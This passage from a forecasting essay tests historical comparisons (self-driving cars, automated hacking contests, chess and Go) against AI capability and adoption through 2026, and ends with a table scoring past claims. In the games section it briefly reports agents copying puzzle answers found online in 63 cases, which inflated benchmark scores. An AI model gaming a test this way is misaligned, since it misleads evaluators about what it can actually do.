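METR's success curve gives a rough check on who is right. For tasks much shorter than an agent's horizon *h*, the chance of failure is about (*t*/*h*)^β, so cutting failures tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, requires a horizon 10^(1/β) times as long. GPT-5's β is about 0.8, so its horizon would have to grow about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. At four months per doubling, each nine takes about 17 months, which supports Karpathy's claim that each nine takes constant effort. By the same formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon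 would complete one-hour tasks about 95% of the time, a little over one nine. These figures assume that β stays the same, and METR has much less evidence about very high success rates than about the 50% level.

Patel raised two objections to the comparison with self-driving cars. Much of the work on driving went into making cars recognise what they saw, whereas language models already have a general understanding of the world. Copying a model is also far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy wasn't sure about the first point but agreed with the second, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than the physical world.

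The second objection mattered a great deal. AutoGPT appeared in spring 2023, and Karpathy dates working coding agents to December 2025, less than three years later. Waymo took about 12 years to get from his perfect drive to a service in 14 cities, a city count reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). For programming that somebody checks, the driving comparison made predictions of both capability and adoption too pessimistic.

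The comparison with self-driving cars predicted better for work that nobody checks before it takes effect, because a passenger can't reject a bad turn the way a programmer can reject a bad change. Agents were still unreliable at booking hotels in 2025, and few people expect one to organise a wedding soon.

The comparison with driverless cars may also be a good guide to jobs. Karpathy suspected that people had moved out of sight, with remote staff helping the cars more than passengers realise. He admitted that he didn't know how Waymo does it. Anthropic's engineers have similarly moved from writing code to directing and reviewing agents.

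Wide use doesn't guarantee a profitable service either. Waymo completed a monthly record of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

### Automated hacking before language models

On 4 August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, which it called the first all-machine hacking tournament (DARPA, 2016). Seven systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack their rivals and repair their own software without breaking it. The final ran for nearly ten hours, according to *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026).

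The winner, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, combined a fuzzer with symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that reach a particular part of the code. Defense One (2016) quotes its maker, David Brumley, explaining that it needed both because fuzzers find shallow bugs quickly but fail on complex cases, while symbolic execution reaches deeper but is slow. Mayhem won even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, according to *The Only Winning Move* (2016).

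Days later Mayhem played against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a leading hacking conference. It came last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the team above it. The winners scored 113,555. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the game.

Someone who extrapolated from this history would have expected slow gains, mostly on shallow bugs, and tools that helped experts instead of replacing them. *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in June 2021, relayed similar conclusions from CSET: machine learning often elaborated on long-standing methods, and many of its most transformative uses still required significant breakthroughs.

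That looked right for several years, but then progress became very fast. In DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final, and the share they patched rose from 25% to 68%. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. The 2025 systems worked on real open-source projects, which were harder to work on than the programs written for the 2016 contest.

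Results against people are more mixed:

- In spring 2025, Claude came 30th of 161 teams in one contest and solved nothing at the much harder PlaidCTF, according to Anthropic.
- *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested four autonomous agents on the fresh puzzles of a live contest with 95 participants, and agents came second overall.
- In July 2026 an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the finals of Codegate, a South Korean contest, as 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reported.
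- Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that AI-assisted teams were faster in tests by the training company Hack The Box, but the best human team solved more puzzles.

The old contests were therefore a poor guide to what AI could do, although CSET's condition about breakthroughs gave fair warning. They were a better guide to its effects. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* observed that companies spend too little time searching for flaws because time costs money. AI has made searching much cheaper, but people still have to judge and fix what it finds. So far that has given curl's maintainers more work, which also fits the expectation that experts would keep their jobs.

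### Games and standard tests

Chess programs took about fifty years of gradual improvement to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved for decades before AlphaGo's sudden leap. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander wrote that he had shared the common belief that a machine able to beat a weak player will soon beat the best one, until he saw this evidence from Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts.

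AI's quick moves from average human performance to beating the best humans are more recent. AlphaCode ranked near the middle of human competitors in February 2022, when Alexander Kruel compared it with AlphaGo. OpenAI's system beat the best human team about three and a half years later.

Public tests are less like games than they appear, because an AI can sometimes find the answers online, which a chess program can't do for a new game. Shapira describes a study in which agents solved 14.4% of an older public set of hacking puzzles but only 6.3% of unreleased ones. Given web search, an agent copied the answer directly in 63 cases. In a cryptography test, the best model scored 97.8% on multiple-choice questions, above the best human expert's 94.1%. On practical puzzles it scored about 55%, while the experts averaged 81%.

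Comparisons with games are almost useless for predicting adoption or jobs. Professional chess survived superhuman programs because audiences like to watch people play, but customers who buy accounting software don't care whether a person wrote it.

### Why a comparison can fail on capability and still help with adoption

Comparisons with earlier programming tools and hacking machines led forecasters to underestimate what AI would be able to do, but they were much more useful for predicting what happened next. The old limits on ability probably didn't carry over because language models learn in a way that COBOL compilers and fuzzers never did. The predictions about what happened next likely held up better because companies still have budgets, old code, security reviews and customers who change their minds.

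Comparisons with games best predicted how AI would do in contest programming, but they were no help in predicting how it would do in the workplace. Comparisons with self-driving cars fell in between. Progress on those cars was slow partly because of the technology and partly because mistakes can have serious consequences, and only the second reason applies to software.

One weakness of this explanation is that I worked it out after seeing the results. The adoption forecasts have also had only a few years to fail.

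### Choosing the comparison afterwards

Revising a reference class once results come in is defensible. In 2021 nobody knew which features of a task would matter most. By 2026 it was clear that AI had improved fastest on tasks where a computer could check the answer, and a forecaster who kept using chess as the comparison would be ignoring that evidence.

With enough past comparisons to choose from, at least one will probably fit by luck. If four unrelated comparisons each have a 30% chance of matching the outcome, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will match. The forecaster can then present that one as the obvious choice. Forecasters can also collect past events that all ended the same way and claim that AI will follow the pattern, as skeptics did with failed programming tools and people who expected rapid progress did with board games that computers had mastered.

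A class revised to fit past results therefore gets no credit for predicting them, and has to be tested on the next forecast. A fair test of "tasks that a computer can check" requires writing down which tasks belong before the next results arrive, including awkward ones such as secure payment sites.

### Mixing several comparisons

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a pioneer of reference class forecasting, suggested using more than one reference class, advice he credits to the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). If the classes give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster needs to think more.

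One way to combine these classes is to average their forecasts, weighting each by how relevant it seems. Of the four histories in the table at the start, only ImageNet implied that AI would beat the best contest programmers by the end of 2027, so equal weights give a 25% chance. AI did beat them, so the Brier penalty is 0.56. That is a bad score, but better than the 1 that someone who trusted chess alone would have received.

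The weights should then change as evidence arrives. AlphaCode reached the middle of the field only seven months after Codex. Suppose that such a jump had a 50% chance if ImageNet was the right comparison and a 5% chance if any of the others was. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on ImageNet is

(0.25 × 0.50) / (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

The forecast rises to 77% and the penalty falls to 0.05. The 5% is a guess that is easy to make in hindsight. If it were 20%, the weight would be 45%.

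How much weight a past case deserves depends on whether the prediction is about capability, adoption or jobs. For capability, the most relevant cases are recent systems trained against automatic checks. For adoption and jobs, earlier programming tools deserve more weight, as do self-driving cars for work where mistakes are serious and nobody reviews the output. Occupations that machines eliminated are also relevant.

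Most people who compared AI with the past gave no date, so few of their claims can be scored.

| Date of claim | Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | CSET | Many of the most transformative uses of machine learning in security need breakthroughs | None | Large gains from language models by 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| From July 2021 | Anyone using chess | AI passes the best contest programmers after about 49 years | 2070 | September 2025 | Too skeptical |
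| From July 2021 | Anyone using ImageNet | AI passes them after about 3 years | 2024 | September 2025 | Too bullish |
| 2023 | Stack Overflow | AI can create code but not software | None | Agents build small products, but people mostly decide what to build | Cannot be scored |
| March 2025 | Ng | Advice not to learn programming will look terrible | None | Companies still employ programmers, but fewer juniors | Cannot be scored |
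| October 2025 | Karpathy | Production software needs a march of nines, as driving did | None | Supervised coding agents arrived fast; unchecked work is still unreliable | Cannot be scored |
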